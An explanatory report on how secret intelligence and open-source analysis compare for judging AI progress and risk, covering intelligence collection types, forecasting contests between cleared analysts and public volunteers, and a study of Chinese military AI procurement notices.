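# Secret Intelligence and Open-Source Analysis in Assessing AI Progress and Risk

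## Public, private and secret evidence about AI

Researchers, companies and governments follow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through public material, such as technical papers, released models, scores on standard tests, government purchase notices and trade figures for computer chips. Governments also have intelligence agencies, which gather information that other states and companies try to hide. Public material leaves gaps on matters that affect safety and security, including how many advanced chips a country can make, what a company's unreleased models can do, and what a rival government plans to do with AI. It is hard to establish how far secret collection fills those gaps, because few people outside government can read what the agencies produce.

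### What intelligence agencies collect

The American intelligence community has eighteen organisations. *How the IC Works*, an official guide it publishes for the public, divides their intelligence collection into six types. One uses open sources, and the other five use people, signals, images, maps and location data built on images, and physical measurements.

Human intelligence is information from people, and it is the oldest type. People who work openly, such as military attachés and debriefers, collect most of it, although the term suggests recruited spies, according to *What is Intelligence?* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations. Signals intelligence consists of intercepts, including calls and messages between people and emissions from radars and other machines. The National Security Agency collects it.

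Imagery includes photographs and radar pictures, many of them from satellites. A satellite image can show a new data centre (a building full of computers), its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not which model engineers are training there.

Measurement and signature intelligence deals with the physical traces that objects give off. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, lists examples in its 2000 page *Measurement and Signature Intelligence (MASINT)*. Heat images show a target's hot spots and how it looks in operation. Other sensors record the sound of a weapon or how much the ground shakes when a vehicle passes. Armed forces use such sensors to warn of missile launches and monitor nuclear tests. A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so the same methods apply to AI in principle.

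Clandestine collection means gathering information without the target's knowledge, through human agents, intercepted communications or covert sensors. The official types of intelligence don't separate clandestine from open collection. For example, an attaché who asks questions at a trade fair is collecting human intelligence openly, and private companies sell satellite images to anyone who pays.

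Intelligence agencies call the information they collect by any method "raw intelligence" until someone has evaluated it. Analysts then compare reports, add context and write finished intelligence, which states a judgement for a policymaker. For example, they might weigh an engineer's intercepted boast about a new chip, which is raw intelligence, against imagery and purchase records to produce a finished estimate of the factory's output. The boast may count for very little in that estimate.

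### Open-source intelligence

*The INT of First Resort*, ODNI's strategy for 2024 to 2026, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence that is derived only from publicly or commercially available information and addresses "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". The older definition in *What is Intelligence?* equates OSINT with the information itself, so every newspaper would count as intelligence. The newer definition is more useful because it separates the information from the work analysts do on it.

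A customs record of chip-making machines is public information. It becomes OSINT when an analyst who wants to know how fast a factory is expanding checks the record against other shipments and the company's accounts, looks for signs of forgery, and reports an answer with a level of confidence. Sean Corbett, a retired British air vice-marshal who served as deputy director of an American intelligence agency, argues in *The Case for Open Source Intelligence* that public information needs the same validation as classified reporting because disinformation is common in it. To decide whether an open-source product can stay unclassified, he suggests asking whether the adversary would behave differently if it knew of the question, and whether it controls the source well enough to plant something false. Both tests apply to AI, since a government that learns which of its websites foreign analysts read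 can close or edit them.

Commercial information is "open" only in a loose sense, because phone-location data and satellite images are for sale, but often at a price that only institutions pay. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a finding by an advisory group to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The group found that commercial data now includes sensitive details about nearly everyone, the kind governments could once get only by targeting a person.

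Journalism overlaps with OSINT but differs in purpose and method. A reporter chooses a story for the public and may rely on confidential informants. An OSINT analyst answers a question set by a decision-maker or a research programme, and uses only material that others can legally obtain. Once a newspaper prints an informant's account, an analyst may use the article as public information but cannot question the informant. Bellingcat, an independent group of investigators, works close to the boundary. After Russia's security service tried to poison the dissident Alexei Navalny in August 2020, Bellingcat's Christo Grozev compared leaked telephone records and flight records with Navalny's own account of his travels and identified the agents who had followed him. CSIS treats this as a triumph of OSINT. But the leaked telephone records fit the official definition poorly, and a government analyst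 might need legal advice before handling them.

American agencies have done open-source work since before the CIA existed. *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024) recounts how Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service on 26 February 1941, modeled on the BBC's monitoring service. Its successor, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, translated foreign news for half a century. In November 2005 the Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, and the CIA's director, Porter Goss, announced a new Open Source Center at the CIA, which would build on the broadcast service (CIA, 2005). Negroponte called the center his response to the commission on weapons of mass destruction, which had urged the agencies to put more effort into openly available information (ODNI, 2005). On 1 October 2015 the CIA renamed it the Open Source Enterprise and moved it into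 a new Directorate of Digital Innovation, according to FAS's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). The Enterprise then became less visible to the public. It shut its own website in 2019, and in 2021 the CIA refused to release one of its reports on North Korean missile tests, although the CIA did not dispute that the report was unclassified, according to *A Push to Elevate Open Source Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2021). Under the 2024 strategy the CIA's director manages OSINT for all the agencies and leaves the daily work to the head of the Enterprise, but CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* noted that the agencies had yet to decide where OSINT should sit.

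### Who holds the evidence about AI

Public evidence is what anyone can obtain. It includes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test because their developers publish the trained parameters, and ministries' notices inviting bids for AI systems. Private evidence is what a company holds and does not publish, such as an unreleased model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities, or a chipmaker's yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Secret evidence is what a state has collected and classified, such as an intercepted conversation between officials about an AI weapon, or an agent's report of what a laboratory has bought.

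The same fact can be private, public or secret evidence, depending on who holds it. A chipmaker's yield begins as private evidence. If an employee tells a newspaper, it becomes public. If a foreign service steals it, that service has secret evidence while the company still believes the number is safe. CSIS thinks it likely that much of what sensitive sources provide also exists somewhere in open data. If so, much secret evidence is also available as public evidence that nobody has yet found or put together.

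Private evidence matters more for AI than it did for Soviet missiles, because companies build the leading models and most of the chips. A government may be able to ask a domestic company what its model can do, or pass a law requiring the company to answer. It has fewer ways to learn about a foreign company's model, and one of them is clandestine collection.

The reliability of evidence is a separate question from whether it is public, private or secret. A classified report may rest on one informant with a motive to lie, and a published test score can overstate the ability of a model that was trained on the test questions.

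### Secrets and mysteries, capability and intention

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' long-range estimates, distinguished secrets from mysteries before a government commission in January 1996 (Nye 1996, *Testimony of Joseph Nye*). He defined a secret as something that one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. Stealing information does not resolve a mystery, because the people one steals from don't know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

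The number of AI chips a company made last year is a secret if the company does not disclose it. What a much larger model will be able to do is partly a mystery, even to the engineers who plan to train it. Whether a government will let AI systems choose military targets in ten years is a mystery until its leaders decide.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, draws nearly the same line between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, and explains how it affects intelligence collection. A puzzle is hard to solve because information is missing, so it can make sense to spend billions on satellites to count warheads. A mystery often comes with too much information, and the analyst must pick out the factors the outcome depends on and judge how they might interact.

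Nye thought clandestine sources could still help with mysteries. He compared them to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw, and open sources to the picture on the box that shows where the pieces go. He guessed that clandestine sources provided perhaps 90 percent of the answer on North Korea, and open sources perhaps 90 percent on the environment, AIDS or economics. He also gave clandestine sources heavy weight on the spread of nuclear weapons. These were a practitioner's illustrations, not measurements. AI resembles both ends of his scale, since much of the research and commerce is open while weapons programmes and chip smuggling are secret. Some specialists go further and hold that open sources are enough for assessing science and technology, a claim researchers can test with forecasting contests.

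Capability is what an actor can do, and intention is what it plans to do. Capabilities tend to leave physical traces such as factories and power lines, and they usually take time to build, so analysts can often count and project them. These projections still depend on politics. Nye told the commission that one might estimate that Iran would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon from its own resources, then have to revise the estimate drastically if nuclear material and experts arrived from the collapsing Soviet Union through black markets. Similarly, an estimate of a country's AI capability that counted only its domestic chips would be too low if smugglers brought in foreign ones.

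People sometimes write down their intentions, but they can change them in a day. A spy can steal a secret written plan, yet it may remain unclear whether the planners will carry it out. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 at least a year in advance, and an analyst later reported that a Hamas exercise matched it. Israel was still unprepared, which CSIS attributes to cognitive bias, because officers fitted new evidence to what they already believed.

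Misreading intentions can also lead to a wrong estimate of capability. American agencies treated Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction as a puzzle about stocks and equipment, and got it wrong. Treverton suggests they might instead have asked what Saddam was thinking, including whether fear of his neighbours could lead him to boast of weapons he did not have.

### Tipping and cueing

Open and secret collection often work in sequence. In tipping and cueing, analysts use a cheap source to decide where to point an expensive one. ESA Φ-lab, a research group at the European Space Agency, describes a version in which one satellite with a wide field of view spots an anomaly and another takes detailed images of that place. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to shipping off the American East Coast. Ships' broadcast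 position signals supply the tips, and software then schedules commercial satellites, including one from China's Jilin-1 series, to take the pictures.

The Department of Defense's *OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* (2023) calls OSINT a "valuable cueing mechanism" for the other intelligence disciplines, meaning that it helps them decide where to look. ODNI wants agencies to stop using their most sensitive capabilities to collect what open sources already provide. With AI, an analyst might use a construction permit to decide which valley to photograph, and an agency might conclude from the photograph that one building there justifies an attempt to intercept its communications.

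This makes credit hard to divide. Even if the intercept answers the question, the permit was still necessary, and an official who later praises the intercept may not mention the permit. Secret evidence can also guide open-source research, as when an analyst learns from a classified report which public records to search.

### Judging classified work from outside

Outsiders learn about secret work through testimony, leaks and declassified summaries, which people select for release, usually for a reason. Nye, who had read the reports, told the commission that clandestine sources on the spread of nuclear weapons had supplied "truly first-rate information". He gave no example in public, so readers have to weigh his judgement without being able to check it.

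Successes of secret collection are especially hard to see. Publishing one may expose the agent or sensor behind it, so an agency has good reason to stay silent while the source is still producing. CSIS supposes that for every exposure by Bellingcat, secret collection has probably averted a handful of crises. That is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, since Bellingcat publishes its results and the agencies mostly cannot. Even without secrecy, averted crises would be hard to count. Treverton notes that the absence of a terrorist attack might reflect good prevention, luck, or a threat that officials had exaggerated. Public inquiries, meanwhile, have revealed some large failures, such as Iraq. Any tally from public evidence therefore under-counts the successes of secret collection by an unknown amount. Classification can also hide ordinary mistakes, so an agency's silence does not prove hidden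 success.

When an official publicly gives a figure for, say, a foreign company's chip production, it may be the classified estimate, an old estimate, the bottom of a range, a rounded figure that the agency cleared for release, or a number from a newspaper that the official can safely repeat. Corbett gives two reasons for classifying an intelligence product, to protect the source and to protect the question or gap behind it, and both discourage candour about numbers. An exact count would warn the manufacturer that somebody is watching closely, while a very wide range would reveal how little the agency knows. A public figure can therefore be wrong even if the classified estimate was right, and it can be correct without any help from secret collection.

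Four questions allow a fair comparison of cases under these limits.

1. What did public sources show? The date matters, because evidence that appeared a year later could not have helped anyone decide at the time.
2. What did officials say or know? A speech is evidence of what an official chose to say, and only sometimes of what the agencies had concluded.
3. What could a secret have changed? If the answer lay in somebody's files, a theft might have settled it. If nobody had yet made the decision, a theft could at most have shown which way people were leaning.
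4. Did anyone later check the answer? A company's accounts, a court case or a physical inspection can show who was right, and until something of that sort appears, agreement between public and official estimates may only mean that both relied on the same source.

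## Forecasters without clearances compared with analysts who had them

Forecasting contests can test whether access to classified information improves judgements, because everyone answers the same questions and events later show who came closer. The US intelligence agencies have taken part in one large comparison of this kind. It grew out of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme to improve how many people's forecasts of world events are combined. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, ran ACE from 2010 to 2015. Over the same years the agencies ran a prediction market for their own analysts on a classified network. Some questions appeared in both ACE and the market, so researchers could compare volunteers who read the news with professionals who could also read intercepts and agents' reports.

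### ACE and the analysts' market

Five teams from universities and industry competed in ACE, and members of the public supplied the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It mainly used prediction polls, in which participants entered probabilities and could revise them as news arrived. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, credit the project's success to training, teamwork and an algorithm that gave proven forecasters more weight. The training taught people to avoid common biases and to start from base rates, which are how often similar events have happened. Each year the project named its top 2 percent of participants "superforecasters" and put them in separate teams.

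Analysts on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) bought and sold contracts that paid out if an event happened by a set date. When a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60 percent. The ICPM used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin and colleagues report a total of about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Analysts joined voluntarily and chose their own questions, and only a few hundred traded regularly.

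The market's record is valuable because the agencies otherwise produce few forecasts that can be scored. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the intelligence community does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates. Most of those estimates use words such as "likely", which makes them hard to mark right or wrong.

### How a Brier score works

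The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts. For an event that either happens or does not, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a country will test a missile before the end of June. If the test takes place, her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If June ends without a test, her score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

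Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90 percent can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50 percent.

Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no". This doubles every score, so 0.09 becomes 0.18 and the scale runs from 0 to 2. The percentage gap between two groups is the same on both scales, but raw scores from different studies may not be comparable.

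ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months while people revised their forecasts. The usual measure was therefore the average daily score for each question, averaged across questions.

### The comparison on 139 questions

In an unpublished 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the ICPM with the Good Judgment Project on 139 of the 161 questions from ACE's third year, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The consultancy Arb examined the paper in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first name is an online handle), a review of studies that compared forecasters with experts. According to the review, four sets of forecasts are relevant to whether access to secrets helps.

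| Forecasters | How their forecasts were combined | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with clearances | Trading on the ICPM | About 0.23 |
| Public volunteers | Trading on the project's own market | About level with the ICPM |
| Public volunteers | Plain average of poll answers | Notably worse than the ICPM |
| Public volunteers | The project's best poll method | About 0.15 |

A score of 0.15 is about 35 percent lower than 0.23. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, put the difference at 34.7 percent. On the 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a 66 percent probability would score 0.23, and one who always gave it 73 percent would score 0.15. On the 0-to-1 scale, the equivalent probabilities are 52 and 61 percent.

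The project called its best method All Surveys Logit. The algorithm took the latest answers from a selection of poll participants and weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then "extremised" the combined forecast, moving it towards 0 or 1, because each participant usually knows only part of the evidence. If several people reach 70 percent from different evidence, the pooled evidence justifies more than 70. One common formula multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent.

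### Why "30 percent better than analysts with secrets" does not follow

The best-known version of the result appeared before the comparison was complete. On 1 November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top outside forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read secret data. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by that date, so the claim probably rested on something else, perhaps data from the year before. Later writers attributed it to Goldstein's paper anyway, and a 2017 article by Mellers and co-authors cited the paper as showing that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent.

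Goldstein's data cannot support that claim, because he did not test a group of only superforecasters. All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed this to Arb in March 2022. The company has since offered an indirect argument. In the fourth year of ACE, it ran a market for superforecasters only and found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit, the method that had beaten the ICPM a year earlier. But this argument combines results from two years with different questions, and the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal.

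Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results of about twenty, so part of its lead may have been luck. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of the winner's accuracy. That answer is fairly convincing, since a lucky winner would more likely have been well ahead of the others.

The difference in aggregation is harder to dismiss. The algorithm used for the public volunteers could drop weak forecasters, give strong ones more weight and move the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent, while the analysts' forecast was the market price. When the volunteers also traded on a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Arb's reviewers have 85 percent confidence in their overall reading of this comparison. They add that the analysts might have closed much of the gap if somebody had polled them and applied the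 same algorithm.

Other research supports that possibility. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, pooling forecasts works because people hold different pieces of evidence and their individual errors partly cancel out. The paper's results also suggest that people who earn the most on a prediction market will keep outperforming if they move to a poll of selected forecasters. The agencies could therefore have polled their best traders.

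AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a project member who said the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent. He added that superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If both figures are right, the two markets were about equally accurate, which agrees with the reviewers' reading of Goldstein.

The scoring may also have favoured the poll. Many ACE questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and closed early if it did. Each daily forecast counted for a fifth of the score if the event happened on the fifth day, but only a hundredth if it never happened and the question stayed open for a hundred days. Participants could therefore improve their expected score by making their early forecasts somewhat higher than they believed. According to technicalities and colleagues,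 this measure determined the rewards of poll participants, while both markets used a rule without this flaw. The effect on the published gap is unknown.

The groups differed in other ways too. The volunteers received gift cards worth $150 a year, while the analysts traded for points alongside their jobs. In a reply to the review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, wrote that the ICPM may not have measured expert opinion, because a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble. He also noted that a classified market has few possible traders, which makes its prices less reliable.

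The fairest comparison is between the two markets, because their participants traded in much the same way. On average, classified access gave the analysts no clear advantage. Either classified information added little on these questions, or something else, such as a shortage of active traders, offset its value. It is not possible to tell which from Goldstein's data.

### Written intelligence reports and the market

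Analysts do most of their forecasting in written reports, so the market's accuracy may be weak evidence of how accurate their normal work is. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tested this by turning predictions from 41 reports into 99 questions. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, and each was a consensus of experts from several agencies. A phrase about the risk of fighting between two groups, for example, might become a question on whether a clash would kill at least 100 people before a given date. Administrators posted the questions on the ICPM, and five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

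The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities that readers drew from the reports. The traders had more recent news, because the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports. But if news explained the market's advantage, one would expect the advantage to be larger after longer delays, and it was smaller. Letting the readers take recent events into account only reduced their average error to 0.394.

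Both sides in this test had clearances, so the results are relevant to how agencies can best combine what their analysts know, but are only weak evidence of what outsiders lack.

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, disputed even the narrower result. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate ...*, Mandel (2019) objected to how readers had turned the reports' prose into numbers. The readers had given their own forecast on each question just before they estimated what the report implied, and Mandel doubted that anyone could set aside an opinion they had just formed. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and their estimates from the reports. Across the five readers, the correlation between the accuracy of the forecasts and the accuracy of the estimates was 0.98. In his view, Stastny and Lehner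 had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original study had left out. The market scored 0.188. The readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 before they read the reports, about the same as the market, and 0.150 afterwards. The readers were clearly good forecasters, but their estimates of the probabilities the analysts meant to convey in the reports scored worst, at 0.252. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, those estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points for the same report.

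The improvement from 0.194 to 0.150 is relevant to the value of secrets because the same people made forecasts before and after reading sensitive finished intelligence. But it is weak evidence, because the readers already had clearances, they had more time to think, and no other group revised its forecasts without the reports. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that improved and 91 that got worse, a difference that chance could explain. Their more useful finding is that when readers moved their own forecasts away from a report's conclusion, they were right to do so in 32 of 37 cases. The analysis in a report may therefore have helped even when its prediction was poor.

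The 41 reports may not represent intelligence writing in general. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and could convert 2,013 into probabilities. Events described as likely tended to happen, though the forecasts were slightly too cautious. Mandel suggests elsewhere that analysts hedge more when they are held accountable for a prediction. Individual officials may instead be too confident, a problem that *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines among about 2,000 of them.

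Mandel asked the agencies to sponsor a clearer trial, in which some analysts would work in the traditional way and others would trade on the same questions. That opportunity passed when funding for the ICPM ended in 2020. IARPA had decided that running a permanent system was not its job and could not find another office to take it over. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market while it ran. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why it was neglected. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as experts' fear of losing status, and 56 percent thought decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities. Nearly half thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were.

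### Where secrets mattered, according to IARPA's director

Jason Matheny managed ACE and then directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. As director, he told Levi Maxey of The Cipher Brief that people with and without clearances had answered the same questions in ACE, and that their accuracy did not differ significantly on most events. He said classified information seemed to make a large difference on a smaller set of events.

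Matheny put weapons tests in the second set, along with leadership decisions in countries that control information tightly. Few people take part in these events, and outsiders can observe little of them. He said unclassified information was highly accurate on elections, economic events, epidemics, and science and technology, provided that someone combined the forecasts well. These subjects have many participants and observers, so much of the relevant knowledge is already available. For social unrest and disease outbreaks, he thought open sources might be faster and more accurate than classified ones. IARPA had found that cancelled restaurant reservations were one of the earliest signs of an outbreak.

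His division is plausible and fits Nye's distinction between secrets, such as missile tests, and mysteries, such as close elections. But Matheny gave no scores and did not say how many questions were in each group. He also had a stake in ACE as its former manager, although his remark about the exceptions is less favorable to open sources than the usual 30 percent claim.

Matheny also described a study in which analysts divided the cost of each type of source by the number of times intelligence products, including the president's daily briefing, cited it. They found that open-source intelligence cost less than one-tenth as much per citation. He said the result was unclassified but did not name the study.

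Counting citations is a poor way to measure value, because an intercept that reveals the date of an attack counts the same as a newspaper article cited for a country's population. The figure also leaves out most of what open sources cost to produce, since newspapers, universities and satellite companies pay for the reporting before an agency uses it. Matheny similarly said that open-source work in the world at large probably far exceeds what the agencies spend. The ratio is good evidence that agencies should check open sources first, but it doesn't measure what would be lost if the expensive collection stopped.

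### Why people trust a classified document more

Matheny also described an experiment on the tendency to treat secrecy as a sign of quality, which Travers and colleagues call the "secrecy heuristic". The researchers make two copies of an unclassified document, mark one unclassified and falsely mark the other classified, and give each reader one at random. Readers of the copy marked classified tend to have more confidence in it, although the text is identical.

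In Matheny's account the readers were intelligence analysts or policymakers. Ruhl's white paper attributes the effect only to "people", and trained analysts may not show it to the same degree. The bias could still explain part of the gap between the ICPM and the volunteers, and Goldstein and his colleagues listed it as one possible explanation.

An example using Brier scores, where lower is better, shows how the bias could do harm. Suppose the true chance of an event, given all the evidence, is 70 percent. An outsider who has only public sources says 60 percent, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. An analyst also has a genuine secret report that justifies moving to 70 percent, which would lower the expected score to 0.21. But she trusts the report too much and says 90 percent, so her expected score is 0.25, worse than the outsider's. A valuable source can therefore lower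 accuracy if its reader gives it too much weight.

### From geopolitical questions to AI

Matheny named machine learning as an example of a technology that open sources cover well. He argued that any technology with broad commercial value produces papers and patents, and that citations to them predict its impact, although the raw number of papers does not. He thought it would be hard to find classified sources that revealed as much about computing. His argument applies to the published part of AI. Someone forecasting whether an open-weight model will reach a certain score by December can run the existing models and read the papers on them, so secret intelligence would add little.

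Matheny's argument is weaker for work that companies do not publish. ACE compared people who had public evidence with people who also had secret evidence, but neither group had companies' private evidence. An engineer who has seen the test results of an unreleased model might forecast its abilities better than either group. The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of expertise. Arb's reviewers suspect that knowledge of machine learning could significantly improve AI forecasts, because understanding how abilities change as models grow takes technical training. They are only 40 percent confident in this, and they recommend looking for machine learning specialists who enjoy forecasting instead of relying on generalists.

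Some AI questions could not have been part of the contest. Researchers can only score a forecast once they know the answer, and ICPM administrators usually settled questions from news reports by organisations such as the BBC and Reuters. The number of AI chips a company made last year, or the existence of a covert programme to build AI weapons, may never be confirmed in public. IARPA also had to choose questions it was willing to show to volunteers. Both limits exclude subjects where a stolen document would help most, so the record probably understates the value of secrets for those subjects.

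An average can also hide a single important success. Suppose outsiders gave the event in one of the 139 questions a 1 percent chance, and a secret source led analysts to give it 60 percent. If the event happened, the analysts would score 0.16 on that question and the outsiders 0.98. Spread over 139 questions, the difference of 0.82 would change the average by about 0.006, or 0.012 on the doubled scale. The gap between the ICPM and the best public method was 0.08. Warning of a surprise attack with an AI-enabled weapon could matter more than the other 138 answers together and still barely change the average.

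Most market questions ran for less than a year, but many AI risks concern a longer period. Over five or ten years, more of the answer is a mystery in Nye's sense. A short-term question about a government's plans for AI is closer to Matheny's category of leadership decisions, where secrets made a difference.

Policymakers also ask for more than forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, divides analysts' work into forming judgements, preparing forecasts and generating insights. An official deciding whether to restrict chip exports needs to know how a foreign company gets its chips as well as the probability that it will have enough of them, and Goldstein's scores measure only the probability.

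A cleaner test for AI forecasting would give the same questions to two similar groups of cleared analysts, show the classified file to one group chosen at random, and combine each group's answers with the same algorithm. The questions, such as whether a named company will release a chip or model by a certain date, would need answers that researchers could later confirm. They would still have to report rare surprises separately from the average.

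## CSET and the Chinese military's contract notices

Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director who thought open sources covered science and technology well, went on to lead the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that depends on them. CSET opened at Georgetown University in Washington in January 2019. It studies how AI and other new technologies affect security, and much of its work is on China. Since 2021 its researchers have published several studies of purchase notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. An intelligence agency could do the same work, but CSET publishes its results.

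### Money, staff and data

Most of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the centre. The foundation expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents. But it worried that useful advice might not be possible so early, and that a centre drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. Open Philanthropy gave two more grants in 2021, for $8 million and $38.92 million, bringing its total to about $102 million. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a $3 million grant in March 2022 for CSET's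 work on AI and cybersecurity.

Several of CSET's founding staff came from the intelligence agencies. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and had earlier monitored Asian-language publications for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. Dewey Murdick, the first director of data science, had managed programmes at IARPA. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy and had studied the Chinese AI industry while living in Beijing.

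CSET's staff also follow the same steps as an intelligence agency's. They collect documents, translate them, clean the data and write judgements for policymakers. CSET publishes English translations of Chinese government plans, including an "AI + Education" plan that it posted in July 2026. It also combines several large databases of scientific papers, among them China's main academic database, CNKI, so that researchers can search Chinese and English work together. But an agency analyst who doubts a contract notice may be able to ask for an intercept or a satellite image, while a CSET analyst can only look for another public record.

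### How the 2025 study found AI contracts

The PLA buys many goods through public tenders and posts a notice when it awards a contract. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 to find out who supplies the PLA with AI. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. Some notices announce the winner of a competition, and others name a single supplier chosen without one. Each notice names the product and the supplier, and about three-quarters give the price.

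The researchers sorted the notices in four steps.

1. They searched a larger collection of procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "neural network", "swarm" and "target recognition", to find notices that might involve AI.
2. They compared each candidate's title with two further lists of terms, one pointing towards AI and one pointing away from it.
3. They gave each notice to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a standard prompt containing their definition of AI-related purchases.
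4. If the title test and the model agreed, they accepted the answer. If they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

The same model then extracted the title, price, winner and bidders from each notice, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

Their broad definition excluded medical systems but included anything that "may involve" developing or using AI, hardware that may contain or enable it, and the collection or processing of data. The title terms that pointed towards AI included "data", "server", "simulation" and "drone". If a unit bought an ordinary server to store its records, the title would pass the keyword test, the model could reasonably classify the server as hardware that may enable AI, and no person would look at the notice because the two tests gave the same result. The 2,857 notices are therefore better evidence about AI and the equipment around it than about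 AI software alone.

Chinese defence groups own hundreds of subsidiaries, which bid under their own names. The notices listed 1,747 different winners. After the researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent companies named on their websites, 1,560 organisations remained. The researchers looked up the age, location, capital and ownership of the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

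### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues divided the 338 repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
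| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the study's totals, averages and share of contracts without prices. The values cover only contracts that listed a price.

Established defence suppliers won the most contracts individually. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities close to the military, won 114 between them. Twenty-five organisations, less than 2 percent of the winners, won 23 percent of all contracts.

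Newer firms won more contracts as a group, although most of their contracts were small. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors started after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, won six. It had already sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that the force has flown around Japan and Taiwan.

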